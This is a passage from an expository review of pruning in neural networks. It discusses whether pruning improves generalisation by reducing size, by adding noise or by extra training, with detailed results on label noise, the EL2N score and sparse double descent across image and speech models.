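In every case, error fell again after the pruned weights were restored, the opposite of what the size-reduction hypothesis predicts. But extra training alone accounted for between about 30% and 85% of the total gain. On ImageNet, the extra training used much lower learning rates than the sparse and final dense phases, which may have limited how much the dense networks could improve. On CIFAR-10, the learning rates were the same, and the advantage of pruning and restoring shrank to 0.08 points, or eight test images. That difference was statistically significant over 16 repetitions, though all 16 started from the same trained network.

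Han and colleagues reported that dense-sparse-dense training lowered both training and validation loss on ImageNet. This suggests better optimisation, and they argued that pruning helps a network escape places where training has stalled. Bartoldson and colleagues studied networks that already fitted their training sets perfectly, so a better fit cannot explain their gains. The two methods also remove different weights. Dense-sparse-dense training removes the smallest ones to limit the damage, but Bartoldson and colleagues found that some damage was useful.

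An experiment with artificial data supports that finding. In *The Impact of Reinitialization on Generalization in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alabdulmohsin, Maennel and Keysers (2021) trained a small network on 256 examples with 128 input variables, only three of which were informative. Ordinary training gave 100% training accuracy but only 50.7% test accuracy. They also trained networks for the same number of steps while repeatedly resetting some of the weights to new random values. Resetting the smallest weights, as in dense-sparse-dense training, raised test accuracy to 53.4%, while resetting randomly chosen weights raised it to 72.9%. Training accuracy was 100% in every case, so the gap ranged from about 27 to 49 points although the networks were the same size.

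Restoring weights does not always help the dense network. Peste, Iofinova and colleagues (2021) alternated between sparse and dense phases throughout training in *AC/DC*. When the sparse phases removed 90% of the weights, a ResNet50 finished with 76.56% accuracy on ImageNet after its weights were restored, compared with 76.84% for ordinary dense training. But their main aim was to produce an accurate sparse network, and with half the weights removed, the sparse network reached 77.05%.

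Apart from any effect of noise, letting removed weights return may help by allowing the network to correct earlier choices about which weights to keep. In *AC/DC on a Budget*, Nittala, Gadhikar and colleagues (2026) examined the same method in a ResNet18 with 90% of its weights removed during the sparse phases. Many returning weights received large gradients, which let the network change which weights it kept. Of the weights in the final sparse network that changed sign after the initial dense phase, most last did so during a later dense phase.

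### Networks with other regularisation

Disrupting a network during training may only replace regularisation that the network lacks. Zaidi, Berariu and colleagues (2022) tested this with a related technique in *When Does Re-initialization Work?* At intervals during training, they multiplied every weight by 0.4 and added a tenth of a new random starting value. Each time, accuracy dropped suddenly and then recovered quickly, much as it does after disruptive pruning.

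Without other regularisation, these resets raised a ResNet-18's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 83.8% to 88.8% with the same amount of training. With carefully tuned data augmentation, weight decay and learning rates, the network scored 95.0% without resets and 94.7% with them, and more resets lowered its accuracy further. The resets helped again when the researchers gave some training images random labels, even with the other methods in use.

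Zaidi and colleagues suggest that the resets partly duplicate weight decay, because both keep the weights small. Removing a network's largest filters could have a similar effect. This effect is unlikely to fully explain the improvement in VGG11, which also improved when the removed filters were restored with their original values.

Pruning gave little benefit in a recent comparison of regularisation methods. In *Regularisation in neural networks*, Opperman, Bosman and Malan (2026) tuned each method separately on ten datasets and trained each network 15 times. Pruning significantly improved test scores on only one dataset, and adding small random values to the weights made results worse on several. They pruned the smallest weights, so they did not test the more disruptive pruning that Bartoldson and colleagues found most effective. Opperman and colleagues regard the conflict between the benefits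 of pruning and those of very large networks as unresolved.

### A gain without any retraining

Noise during training cannot explain an improvement that appears before any retraining. Irigoyen, Söhler and Kirkedal (2025), in *Pruning as Regularization*, pruned Whisper-small, a speech recognition model with 244 million weights, and tested it without retraining. Before pruning, its word error rate on a difficult set of recordings was 11.64%. Removing the smallest half of the weights in one component, the decoder's self-attention, lowered this to 9.26%, so this pruning step had negative instability, as defined above.

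Irigoyen and colleagues tried many components and sparsities and highlighted the most striking results, so the reported gain is probably somewhat too large. But the same pruned model also improved on two other collections of speech, where error fell from 20.99% to 18.45% and from 6.43% to 5.79%. When they instead removed half the weights from the encoder's self-attention, the error on the original recordings rose to 13.06%. The choice of weights again mattered, but here the benefit came from the removal itself.

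## Repeating the retraining without removing any weights

Whisper-small improved without retraining, but most pruned networks are retrained extensively. Iterative pruning removes weights in rounds and repeats most of the training schedule after each one. Jin and colleagues tested these two changes separately. On standard image datasets, a dense network given the same extra training did at least as well as the best network from their main pruning method. When many training labels were wrong, the extra training helped little, and networks with fewer weights often did far better than the dense original.

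### The two controls

Jin and colleagues used five combinations of network and dataset: LeNet on MNIST digits, ResNet20 and VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, ResNet32 on CIFAR-100, and ResNet50 on ImageNet. They removed the smallest 20% of the remaining weights in each round. On CIFAR-10, the first training took 160 passes through the data and each later round took 150. After 21 rounds, a VGG-16 had lost 99.08% of its weights and trained for about 3,300 passes.

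Extended dense training, the first control, retrains the network without removing any weights. The dense network gets as many passes over the training data as the pruned one, and its learning rate rises and falls on the same schedule. For the second control, which reduces the network's size without the retraining, Jin and colleagues built a series of dense networks, each 80% as wide as the last, and trained each one for the standard time.

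They chose the network with the lowest validation error from each series and reported its test error. The controls were therefore selected from many networks, as the pruned networks were. Prechelt's dense networks in the 1990s did not have this advantage.

They also repeated the experiments with label noise. The share of wrong labels was 5%, 10% or 15% for the digits, 15%, 30% or 60% for the two CIFAR collections, and 15% for ImageNet. This added 13 noisy benchmarks to the five clean ones.

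### Extra training on clean data

The table gives test error on four of the clean benchmarks.

| Network and images | Dense, standard training (%) | Pruned (%) | Dense, extended training (%) | Narrower dense (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 8.2 | 7.7 | 7.6 | 8.4 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 6.6 | 5.9 | 6.0 | 6.7 |
| ResNet32, CIFAR-100 | 30.3 | 29.9 | 29.0 | 30.4 |

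On these four benchmarks, pruning lowered test error by 0.3 to 0.7 points. Training the dense network for longer matched or beat pruning on all four, and on ImageNet both methods reached 23.4% error. As long as at least 1% of VGG-16's weights remained, Jin and colleagues could not distinguish the pruned network's test error from that of a dense network with the same amount of training.

The narrower networks had higher test error than the pruned ones on every clean benchmark except LeNet. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 they were no better than the full-size dense network. Having fewer weights was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the gain.

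Jin and colleagues also compared extended dense training with four other pruning methods. Two rank weights using gradients, one removes weights at random, and one resets the surviving weights to their early values, as Frankle and Carbin did. Only the last of these beat extended dense training, and only on LeNet, with an error of 1.5% against 1.8%. Frankle and Carbin had also found a small gain on digits with a LeNet, and extra training does not seem to explain all of it. Jin and colleagues suspect that pruning matters more for LeNet because they trained it without explicit regularisation, but they did not test this.

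The control does not show whether the gain came from longer training or from the repeated returns to a high learning rate. Gadhikar, Nelaturu and Burkholz (2024), in *Cyclic Sparse Training*, also credit the repeated schedule. They removed weights before training and then trained the sparse network in several cycles, which beat standard iterative pruning in some cases. They conjecture that the cycles let the network explore more solutions and reach a lower training loss. At high sparsity the cycles alone were not competitive, but adding a single pruning step after them matched the best iterative methods with less computation.

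An earlier abstract, *On the Generalization Improvement from Neural Network Pruning*, reports that each design choice in pruning, including the learning-rate schedule, contributes only a little compared with the whole procedure. That is hard to reconcile with a control in which repeating the schedule reproduced the whole gain on clean data, unless the gain depends on changing the training length and the schedule together.

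### Smaller networks and wrong labels

With wrong labels in the training set, the two controls changed places. The table gives test error on six of the 13 noisy benchmarks.

| Network | Wrong labels (%) | Dense, standard training (%) | Dense, extended training (%) | Pruned (%) | Narrower dense (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 15 | 13.4 | 13.0 | 10.0 | 6.1 |
| ResNet20 | 60 | 40.3 | 39.9 | 25.4 | 25.3 |
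| VGG-16 | 15 | 17.5 | 16.0 | 12.5 | 14.3 |
| VGG-16 | 30 | 31.5 | 28.2 | 15.5 | 17.4 |
| VGG-16 | 60 | 62.7 | 59.5 | 25.3 | 26.8 |
| ResNet32 | 60 | 61.0 | 60.6 | 55.8 | 57.9 |

At its best sparsity, the pruned network beat the dense one on 11 of the 13 benchmarks and matched it on the other two. Jin and colleagues report gains for VGG-16 of 5.2, 16.1 and 34.6 points at 15%, 30% and 60% noise, though their tables imply a gain of about 37 points at 60%. Extended dense training did worse than pruning on 9 of the 13 benchmarks, by as much as 34.2 points for VGG-16.

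Narrower networks recovered most of the benefit. The narrower VGG-16 achieved about 63% of pruning's gain at 15% noise and 96% at 60% noise, although it had only the standard amount of training. ResNet20 did equally well whether Jin and colleagues pruned it or narrowed it. The narrower LeNet beat the pruned one by almost four points at 15% noise. The ResNet50 results are unclear, because pruning did better by 0.36 points according to the text, but the narrower network did better by 1.4 according to the table. The table's figure for the narrower network, 24.75%, also appears as the result of a different experiment, so it may be a copying error.

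The choice of weights to remove mattered less than one might expect. Random removal beat magnitude pruning on 9 of the 13 noisy benchmarks, although it did worse for VGG-16 at every noise level. This is easier to explain if the benefit comes from the smaller size. But size was not the only influence. Resetting the surviving weights to their early values after each round cut LeNet's error at 15% noise from 10.0% to 4.4%, perhaps because it erased some of what the network had memorised.

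Jin and colleagues also compared pruned networks with narrower ones. They removed all the chosen weights at once, retrained, and gave the narrower networks the same number of training steps. Under label noise, test error changed similarly in both kinds of network as they became smaller.

The researchers then listed the 10% of training examples whose loss each method changed most. They measured the overlap between the two lists as the number of examples on both divided by the number on at least one, which would be about 0.05 for two random lists. For VGG-16, the overlap was 0.57, 0.27 and 0.12 at the three noise levels. But if each method had chosen at random from the wrongly labelled images, the overlap would have been 0.50, 0.20 and 0.09. Most of the overlap could therefore come from both methods failing to fit wrong labels, rather than from both affecting the same particular images.

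### A score for each training example

To find out how pruning improved accuracy, Jin and colleagues compared the training loss of the pruned and dense networks on different groups of examples. They sorted the examples by the EL2N score, short for "error L2-norm", which Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, proposed as a way to find the examples that matter most for learning. Write *p*(*x*) for the list of probabilities that a partly trained network gives to the classes for image *x*, and *y* for a list with a one for the labelled class and zeros elsewhere. The score is the average length of the difference between them:

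$$
\text{EL2N}(x,y)=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert p(x)-y\rVert_2 .
$$

The average is over several networks with different random starting weights. Suppose a network shown a picture of a cat assigns probabilities of 0.7 to cat, 0.2 to dog and 0.1 to bird. If the label is "cat", the differences are −0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the score is √0.14, or about 0.37. If the picture is mislabelled "dog", the differences are 0.7, −0.8 and 0.1, and the score rises to about 1.07.

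Paul and colleagues justified this score by analysing a single training step. They proved an upper limit on how much leaving one example out of the step can change the rate at which the loss on any other example falls. The limit is a constant times the size of the omitted example's gradient. For the usual classification loss, that size is roughly proportional to the length of *p*(*x*) − *y* after the first few passes through the data. An example with a low score therefore has little influence at that step, while one with a high score may or may not have a large influence. The argument does not extend easily to a whole training run.

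Paul and colleagues discarded the lowest-scoring half of CIFAR-10's training images without losing accuracy. But including the very highest-scoring images reduced accuracy. When the researchers trained on only 40% of the images, the best selection left out the 500 or so highest-scoring ones, and it left out more after they randomised a tenth of the labels. Many of the highest-scoring images were odd examples of their class or had doubtful labels.

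Kirsch (2023), in *Does "Deep Learning on a Data Diet" reproduce?*, confirmed the results for EL2N scores. Discarding images by a related score, calculated before any training, worked no better than discarding them at random, and Kirsch traced the original result for that score to a software bug. Jin and colleagues calculated their EL2N scores after a tenth of the training, so the bug does not undermine their analysis.

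### Lower training loss on clean data

Jin and colleagues divided the training set into 20 equal groups by score, with higher scores for more difficult images. On clean data, at the sparsity with the best validation error, in every group the pruned network's training loss was lower than the dense network's or about the same. The reduction was 3.5 to 71 times as large for the highest-scoring fifth of the examples as for the rest.

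The two controls suggest why. Training the dense network for longer also lowered the loss in almost every group, while narrowing the network raised it at every width. A dense network already fits most easy images well by the end of the standard schedule, so extra cycles can improve its fit more on the difficult ones.

Jin and colleagues tested whether the better fit to difficult images was harmful, as it could be if the networks were memorising the images' peculiarities. They removed the 20% of training examples whose loss pruning had reduced most, and trained a dense network on the rest. On four of the five benchmarks, its test error was 0.34 to 0.78 points higher than when they removed a random 20%. On CIFAR-100, they found a similar difference only after making the network eight times as wide. The images that pruned networks fitted better were therefore more useful than average for classifying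 new ones.

Results on CIFAR-10 at higher sparsities provide some evidence for the classical account. A ResNet20 with 83.22% of its weights removed and a VGG-16 with 99.08% removed had higher training loss than their dense originals but lower test error. The loss rose most on certain groups of high-scoring images, some of which had ambiguous or wrong labels.

Jin and colleagues tested whether the images that the pruned networks fitted worse were harmful. They trained dense networks on 40% of the training set, including either the images whose loss had risen most or the same number of random ones. Test error was higher with the images whose loss had risen, by up to 0.35 points for ResNet20 and 0.54 for VGG-16. These images made up only a fortieth of each training sample, and the researchers used a reduced training set because the effect of so few images is hard to detect in the full one. Fitting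 them less closely may have helped the pruned networks a little, but for VGG-16, extended dense training achieved much the same test error as pruning.

### Higher training loss on wrong labels

With label noise, the best pruned networks usually fitted their training sets worse than the dense networks did, and the difference was largest on the wrong labels. At 15% noise, the dense VGG-16 had an average loss of 0.06 on wrongly labelled images and 0.03 on the others. The loss is a negative logarithm, so the network typically gave these labels probabilities of about 94% and 97%, which means it had memorised the wrong labels almost as thoroughly as it had learned the right ones. After pruning, the losses were 3.28 and 0.31, or typical probabilities of about 4% and 73%, so pruning made the network less confident in correct labels but stopped it from learning most of the wrong ones.

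The loss on wrong labels rose on 11 of the 13 benchmarks. One exception was ResNet50 on ImageNet, where pruning lowered this loss from 7.53 to 7.34. The dense ResNet50 gave the wrong labels a typical probability of only 0.05%, so pruning had little memorisation to prevent, and test error fell by only about 0.3 points.

To remove wrong labels instead of weights, Jin and colleagues then discarded every training image that the pruned network misclassified and trained a dense network on the rest for the same number of steps. At 60% noise, this dense VGG-16 had a test error of 17.8%, compared with 25.5% for the pruned network in the same experiment and 62.7% for the dense network trained on all the images. Across the noisy benchmarks, dense networks trained on the filtered images matched or beat the pruned ones. The dense network's many weights were harmful because they let it memorise wrong labels,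 and they did little harm once most of those labels were gone.

Other forms of regularisation can also prevent memorisation without removing weights. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a penalty based on how well an extra output of the network can predict random labels. The researchers trained a vision transformer on ImageNet with 10% of the labels wrong. As they strengthened the penalty, training accuracy fell on the wrongly labelled images but stayed high on the others. Test accuracy peaked at a strength where the network memorised few of the wrong labels, and the gap between training and test accuracy narrowed.

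### The gap on clean and noisy data

According to the overfitting account, a dense network fits its training set too closely, and pruning helps by loosening the fit. But on clean data, Jin and colleagues found that networks pruned to the best sparsity fitted their training sets as well as the dense networks did, or better. In 1993, Hassibi and colleagues had seen the pattern the account predicts, though their artificial classes overlapped, so some of their training examples were bound to be misleading.

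Someone who compared only the gaps between training and test accuracy could easily miss this result. Jin and colleagues reported training loss, not training accuracy. But a network such as VGG-16 already classifies nearly all of CIFAR-10's training images correctly, so its training accuracy can barely rise, and a gain of 0.7 points in test accuracy must narrow the gap by nearly as much. Judging by the gap alone, a reader would conclude that pruning had reduced overfitting, even though the pruned network had the lower training loss.

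When many training labels are wrong, the gap changes in the right direction but exaggerates the improvement in test accuracy. The training losses give a rough estimate of this effect for VGG-16 at 60% noise. The dense network fitted most of its training labels, right and wrong, and scored 37% on the test set, so its gap was probably between 50 and 60 points. The pruned network typically gave the wrong labels a probability of about 8%, close to the 6.7% expected from a network that had learned only how common each kind of mistake was. If it fitted almost none of the wrong labels, it could match only about 40% of the training labels, yet it scored about 75% on the test set, so its gap would be about −35 points or lower. Pruning would then have reduced the gap by some 90 points while raising test accuracy by 37, because training accuracy counts disagreement with a wrong label as a mistake.

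### Wider networks and the number of removable weights

If pruning finds the right capacity for a task, as Han and colleagues suggested, it should leave about the same number of weights however wide the original network was. Schoots, Jackson and colleagues tested this in *The Propensity for Density in Feed-Forward Models* (2024). They trained networks of different widths, then repeatedly removed the smallest 2% of the weights in each layer, without retraining, until validation accuracy had fallen by 5%. The table gives their results for fully connected networks on MNIST. The numbers of weights left are calculated from the average share remaining.

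| Width (standard = 1) | Weights before pruning | Share left (%) | Weights left (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 23,920 | 70.6 | 17,000 |
| 0.5 | 125,600 | 50.7 | 64,000 |
| 1 | 266,200 | 43.3 | 115,000 |
| 2 | 592,400 | 39.0 | 231,000 |
| 5 | 1,931,000 | 32.2 | 622,000 |

The number of weights left after pruning depends heavily on the size of the original network, so it is a poor measure of how much capacity the task needs. The widest network kept 32% of its weights, which is more weights than the second-widest network had before pruning. It would have kept about 6% if the number left depended only on the task. Small residual networks on CIFAR-10 kept between 53% and 55% of their weights at every width.

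The experiment also shows that networks can have spare weights without detectable overfitting. Schoots and colleagues stopped training the MNIST networks at a fixed loss and detected no overfitting, yet they could remove more than half the weights from networks of standard width or wider.

Retraining, or a better way of choosing which weights to remove, might have produced smaller networks. Schoots and colleagues looked for the cause in the networks' starting weights and in differences between what narrow and wide networks learn, but the results varied with the type of network.

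### Limits and later tests

Jin and colleagues ran each experiment three times with different random seeds. They counted two methods as different if the average difference was at least one standard deviation from zero, which is a lenient test. If they used the standard deviation of the three differences, and results are normally distributed, the test would count two equally good methods as different about 23% of the time. That would produce about four false differences over 18 benchmarks. Such errors could affect counts such as "9 of 13", or the half-point lead of the pruned ResNet32 over its narrower version, but not differences of 10 or 30 points under heavy noise.

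Small real differences could also go undetected with only three runs. The researchers report that extended dense training matches pruning, but their evidence rules out only a large advantage for pruning, not one of one or two tenths of a point. All the networks were image classifiers, and the added wrong labels were random, whereas human labellers tend to confuse similar classes.

Giving pruned and dense networks the same total amount of training may also not be enough for a fair comparison, because the timing of the training matters. *The Journey Matters* (2025) pruned networks during their initial training and varied how much of a fixed amount of computation came before, during and after pruning. When the pruning phase took up half the computation, the loss was lowest in seven of eight cases with a quarter before pruning and a quarter after. Jin and colleagues repeated one basic schedule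 for both pruned and dense networks, and a schedule designed for either type might have favoured it.

The most direct recent challenge comes from *Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026), which freezes a trained network's weights and learns only which ones to switch off. With 20% to 40% of its weights removed, the network matched or beat its dense original on kinds of images absent from training. Extra training of the weights cannot explain this result, but learning which weights to remove is itself a form of training, which the dense original did not receive. The test images also came from different sources than the training images, so the gain may not carry over to the ordinary test sets that Jin and colleagues used. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated both of their controls on any kind of data.

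## Pruning networks trained on wrong labels

Jin and colleagues got their large gains on wrong labels at the best sparsity for each benchmark. At other sparsities, pruning can make overfitting worse. In *Sparse Double Descent*, He, Xie and colleagues (2022) measured accuracy after every round of pruning. With wrong labels in the training set, test accuracy first fell as they pruned further, then rose, and finally collapsed.

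### How a perfect fit copies label errors

A network that fits wrong labels tends to make the same errors on new data. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, report that when 30% of the dogs in CIFAR-10's training set are labelled "cat", a ResNet trained to a perfect fit classifies roughly 30% of new dogs as cats, while the other classes are unaffected.

In another experiment, Nakkiran and Bansal trained a network to classify images only as animals or objects. They labelled 30% of the cats as objects, so 3% of all training labels were wrong. The trained network classified roughly 30% of new cats as objects but classified most other animals correctly, although no label had distinguished cats from other animals.

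The nearest-neighbour rule, a simpler classifier, shows how this can happen. It gives each new image the label of the most similar training image. If 30% of the training dogs are labelled "cat", a new dog has about a 30% chance of being matched to one of them and labelled "cat" too. Nakkiran and Bansal proved a version of their claim for this rule and suspect that neural networks also label images according to similar training images.

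The dense VGG-16 networks in Jin and colleagues' experiments fit this account closely, since their test error was only slightly above the share of wrong labels at every noise level. Very wide networks reproduce fewer of the errors. Arora, Irto and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying lottery tickets under label noise*, trained networks on handwritten digits with about 18% of the labels wrong. Their widest two-layer network, with 7.9 million weights, misclassified only 6.7% of new digits.

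### Four phases as sparsity rises

He et al. trained LeNet-300-100 on MNIST and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, after shuffling the labels of 20%, 40% or 80% of the training images. With ten classes, about a tenth of the shuffled labels stay correct by chance, so at 20% noise about 18% of the labels are wrong. They followed the lottery ticket procedure, training for 160 or 200 epochs in each round and removing the smallest 20% of the remaining weights. They repeated the MNIST experiments five times and the others three times.

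They divided the results into four phases:

| Phase | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light (low sparsity) | About the same as the dense network's | About the same as the dense network's | Little change |
| Critical | Holds at first, then starts to fall | Falls, then starts to recover | Widens, then starts to narrow |
| Sweet (high sparsity) | Falls | Rises to a peak | Narrows |
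| Collapsed (extreme sparsity) | Falls steeply | Falls steeply | No longer informative |

The critical phase lies around the interpolation threshold, where test accuracy drops as it does in double descent with network width. In the sweet phase, the network has too few weights to memorise the wrong labels but enough to learn the classes. In the collapsed phase, it has too few even to learn the classes.

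The widening gap in the critical phase is a sign of overfitting in the strict sense, because training accuracy holds while test accuracy falls. The narrowing in the sweet phase is harder to interpret, because much of it can come from lower training accuracy. A network that learned the true classes perfectly and ignored every wrong label would match only about 82% of the training labels on MNIST or CIFAR-10 at 20% noise, 64% at 40% and 28% at 80%, so the gap can even become negative. In the collapsed phase both accuracies fall towards the level of guessing, so a small gap there is not evidence of good generalisation.

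More label noise moved the critical phase to lower sparsities and the sweet phase to higher ones. One would expect this if memorising more wrong labels takes more weights. Fewer rounds of pruning would then bring the network to the point where it can only just fit its training set, and it would have to lose more weights before it stopped memorising.

Test accuracy can fall sharply before it recovers with further pruning. In *DSD²*, Quétu and Tartaglione (2023) pruned a VGG-like network with 4.9 million weights on versions of CIFAR-10 with noisy labels. At 20% noise, test accuracy was 60.2% after two rounds of pruning and 74.5% after 25 rounds, when fewer than 0.4% of the weights remained. At 50% noise, it was 38.6% after three rounds and 64.4% after 27. Stopping as soon as accuracy fell would have left a much worse network than continuing to prune.

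### Whether the number of weights causes the phases

He and colleagues varied nearly every part of the procedure and found the same pattern. They ranked weights by magnitude, by magnitude times gradient, and at random. They also tried two more realistic kinds of label noise, one that swapped labels between similar classes, such as cats and dogs or trucks and cars, and one that moved labels to the adjacent class in the list. The pattern also appeared with VGG-16, and with a ResNet-101 on a reduced version of ImageNet.

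Random removal is the most informative of these checks. On MNIST, every round started from the original weights and lasted equally long, so training did not accumulate across rounds, and the random choice of which weights to remove carried over nothing from earlier training. The number of weights changed between rounds, and test accuracy still fell, rose and fell again. This supports the size-reduction hypothesis for heavily pruned networks trained on wrong labels, but contradicts it for moderately pruned ones, whose smaller size made them generalise worse.

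He et al. also tried three other ways of retraining. Two continued from the final weights, one at a low learning rate and the other with the original learning-rate schedule. The third gave the remaining weights new random values in every round. All three produced the dip and the recovery, so neither the accumulated training nor the original starting weights can be essential to them.

Surprisingly, restarted networks sometimes did much better than winning tickets of the same sparsity. Their critical and sweet phases both came at lower sparsities, so a restarted network could already have recovered while the ticket was still in its dip. Frankle and Carbin had found that winning tickets learn faster than restarted networks, and on noisy data this speed probably also helps them fit wrong labels. Quétu and Tartaglione found that restarted networks did worse than tickets on CIFAR-100 with only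 10% noise. With so few wrong labels, fitting the training set well may matter more than avoiding memorising it.

Finally, He and colleagues took trained networks from each phase, restored the removed weights with a value of zero, and trained each whole network again for as long as before. On CIFAR they used a learning rate of 0.001, a hundredth of the starting rate, and in some runs 0.0001. Networks from the sweet phase began to overfit severely and lost their advantage in test accuracy.

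Bartoldson and colleagues had found the opposite on clean labels, where networks kept nearly all the benefit of pruning after the pruned filters were restored. Both results are plausible. The benefit can remain after the weights are restored if pruning helps by disturbing the network during training, but it should disappear once training resumes with those weights if pruning helps by leaving too few weights to memorise wrong labels.

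### Flatness and distance from the starting weights

He and colleagues argue that flatness, which Bartoldson and colleagues had credited for the benefit of pruning, cannot explain the four phases. They considered it unfair to compare flatness directly between networks of different sparsities, which have different numbers of weights, so they used the restored networks instead. If a sparse network sat in a wide, flat basin of the full network's loss surface, training with a small learning rate should have left it there, but it moved away.

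They also measured the loss along the straight line from each sparse solution to the solution the network reached after restoration. For networks in the sweet phase, training loss fell steadily along this line, so the sparse solution was not a minimum for the full network. Only the mask, which held the pruned weights at zero, had kept training from lowering the loss further. The solutions reached after restoration were sharper than the original dense ones, and tended to be sharper the sparser the network had been.

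This is good evidence that the accuracy of heavily pruned networks does not come from a flat minimum of the dense network's loss. It is weaker evidence about whether their solutions are flat with respect to the remaining weights, the only ones that can change while the mask is in place.

He and colleagues' own hypothesis is that test accuracy depends on how far training moves the weights from their starting values. Earlier researchers had linked memorising wrong labels to moving far from the start. The distance counts removed weights as zero. If *w*ᵢ⁰ is the starting value of weight *i* and *w*ᵢ its final value, then

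$$
D^2=\sum_{i\ \text{removed}}(w_i^0)^2+\sum_{i\ \text{kept}}(w_i-w_i^0)^2 .
$$

Suppose a network has two weights that start at 0.5 and 0.4. If pruning removes the first and training moves the second to 1.6, the distance from the starting weights is √(0.25 + 1.44), or 1.3.

On MNIST with 20% label noise, the distance between a network's starting and trained weights peaked at about the sparsity where test accuracy was lowest, then declined as accuracy recovered. Distance and test accuracy matched less closely on CIFAR, where networks in the critical phase had lower test accuracy than the dense network but had not moved further from their starting weights.

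He and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the scaling problem that also affects many measures of flatness. Rescaling the layers can change the distance without changing any prediction. Batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's output, makes the problem worse.

Another reason for caution is that part of the distance's decline in the sweet phase could follow from the formula alone. As sparsity approaches 100%, almost every term comes from removed weights, so the distance must approach the length of the vector of starting values, whatever the network has learned. If the distance is larger than that at moderate sparsity, it has to fall eventually. He and colleagues claim only that distance correlates with test accuracy to some extent, and leave a proof to others.

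### Clean labels and the best training epoch

He and colleagues did not see the pattern when they pruned ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. They suggest that any dip may be too small to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations, and that pruning may offset it by regularising the network in other ways, such as by adding noise. They add that the critical phase is often narrow and the sweet phase generally begins above 90% sparsity, so studies that test only a few sparsities could miss both.

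The same pattern can appear when the wrong labels are human mistakes rather than artificial noise. Quétu, Milovanović and Tartaglione (2023), in *Sparse Double Descent in Vision Transformers*, found it in both a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer trained on a version of CIFAR-100 that paid workers had labelled, with some mistakes.

However, a wide gap between training and test accuracy does not predict a dip. Quétu and Tartaglione trained networks on flower photographs, with only ten training images for each of 102 classes. The gap was huge, but test accuracy did not dip and recover as they removed weights. They attribute the gap to the networks' failure to learn the right features from so few images, rather than to noise. On ImageNet, a ResNet-18's accuracy was 68.9% with all its weights, 69.3% with half and 67.5% with an eighth. Quétu and Tartaglione think such networks are too small to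 show the earlier phases on ImageNet.

The dip also depends on when training stops. In their main results, He and colleagues use the accuracy at the end of training. When they instead took each network's highest test accuracy from any pass through the data, the dip nearly disappeared, and accuracy generally rose from the light phase to the early part of the sweet phase.

Networks usually learn the true classes before they memorise wrong labels, which would explain the difference. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) followed fully connected networks through training at four noise levels. After five passes through the data at the lowest level, 20%, the networks gave the correct class for 96% of the mislabelled training examples. Test accuracy peaked between the third and sixth passes, and memorisation began only around the tenth.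 Stopping at the peak therefore avoids most of the harm without removing any weights, as Caruana and colleagues found for oversized networks in 2000.

Pruning still appears to help, since the highest test accuracy reached during training also rose with sparsity. But choosing the best training pass by its test accuracy overstates how well every network generalises.

### Starting size and the best pruned size

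If a pruned network does best when it has too few weights to memorise wrong labels but enough to learn the classes, its best size should depend mainly on the task. Arora and colleagues tested this by pruning networks of many widths, all trained with 20% label noise. The table shows some of their results, averaged over three runs.

| Network and images | Weights before | Weights at best pruned size | Test error before (%) | Test error after (%) |
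|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-layer, MNIST | 45,200 | 6,061 | 10.5 | 4.8 |
| Three-layer, MNIST | 266,200 | 5,987 | 16.3 | 7.1 |
| Three-layer, MNIST | 8,841,000 | 17,094 | 9.1 | 9.7 |
| Two-layer, MNIST | 7,940,000 | 29,990 | 6.7 | 9.7 |
| ResNet-6, MNIST | 4,297,080 | 20,286 | 5.7 | 1.3 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 128,271 | 17,211 | 14.3 | 14.1 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 1,689,080 | 19,647 | 18.7 | 13.0 |
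| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 23,725,050 | 57,356 | 13.7 | 12.9 |

Across the three-layer networks and the ResNet-18s, starting sizes varied by a factor of about 200, but the best pruned sizes varied by a factor of only about 3.5. Schoots and colleagues found a much stronger dependence on starting size in networks trained on clean digits, whose sizes spanned an 81-fold range before pruning and a 37-fold range after. But they measured how many weights a trained network could lose without much damage, whereas Arora and colleagues looked for the size at which a retrained network does best.

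Easier tasks also needed fewer weights. When Arora and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on only five of CIFAR-10's classes, the best pruned network had 16,312 weights, against 39,843 for all ten classes. These estimates are coarse because the two sizes are only four rounds of pruning apart, and the best networks for seven, eight and nine classes all came from the same round.

Arora and colleagues conclude that pruning can rescue dense networks that generalise badly, and that the error after pruning hardly depends on the error before it. Their results for ResNet-18 support this, but those for fully connected networks on MNIST do not. The error after pruning rose from 4.8% for the smallest three-layer network to 9.7% for the largest, and the widest dense networks did better than their pruned versions. Making a network very wide can evidently avoid much of the harm from wrong labels, as can making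 it very sparse. Arora and colleagues also chose the best pruned size by test error, so small gains, such as 0.8 points for the widest ResNet-18, may be partly luck.

They describe the change in the gap between training and test accuracy as a significant improvement, since the best pruned networks no longer fit the training set perfectly. As with Jin and colleagues' VGG-16, the gap exaggerates the improvement. A ResNet-18 with 10.5 million weights fitted the training set perfectly and had a test error of 14.6%, so its gap was 14.6 points. Its best pruned version had a test error of 12.8%. If the pruned network fitted none of the wrong labels, and was as accurate on correctly labelled training images as on new ones, it would match about 72% of the training labels and its gap would be about −15 points. The gap would have fallen by about 30 points, while test accuracy rose by 1.8 points.

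The networks' predicted probabilities show more directly what they learned. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the dense networks were overconfident, while the best pruned networks were slightly underconfident about the true classes. When Arora and colleagues added noise to the test labels too, the pruned networks' probabilities matched those labels well. A network that has learned how often labels are wrong should give "dog" a probability of about 82% even for an obvious dog. It still answers "dog" every time, unlike a network that copies individual errors.

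### Studies that report only the best sparsity

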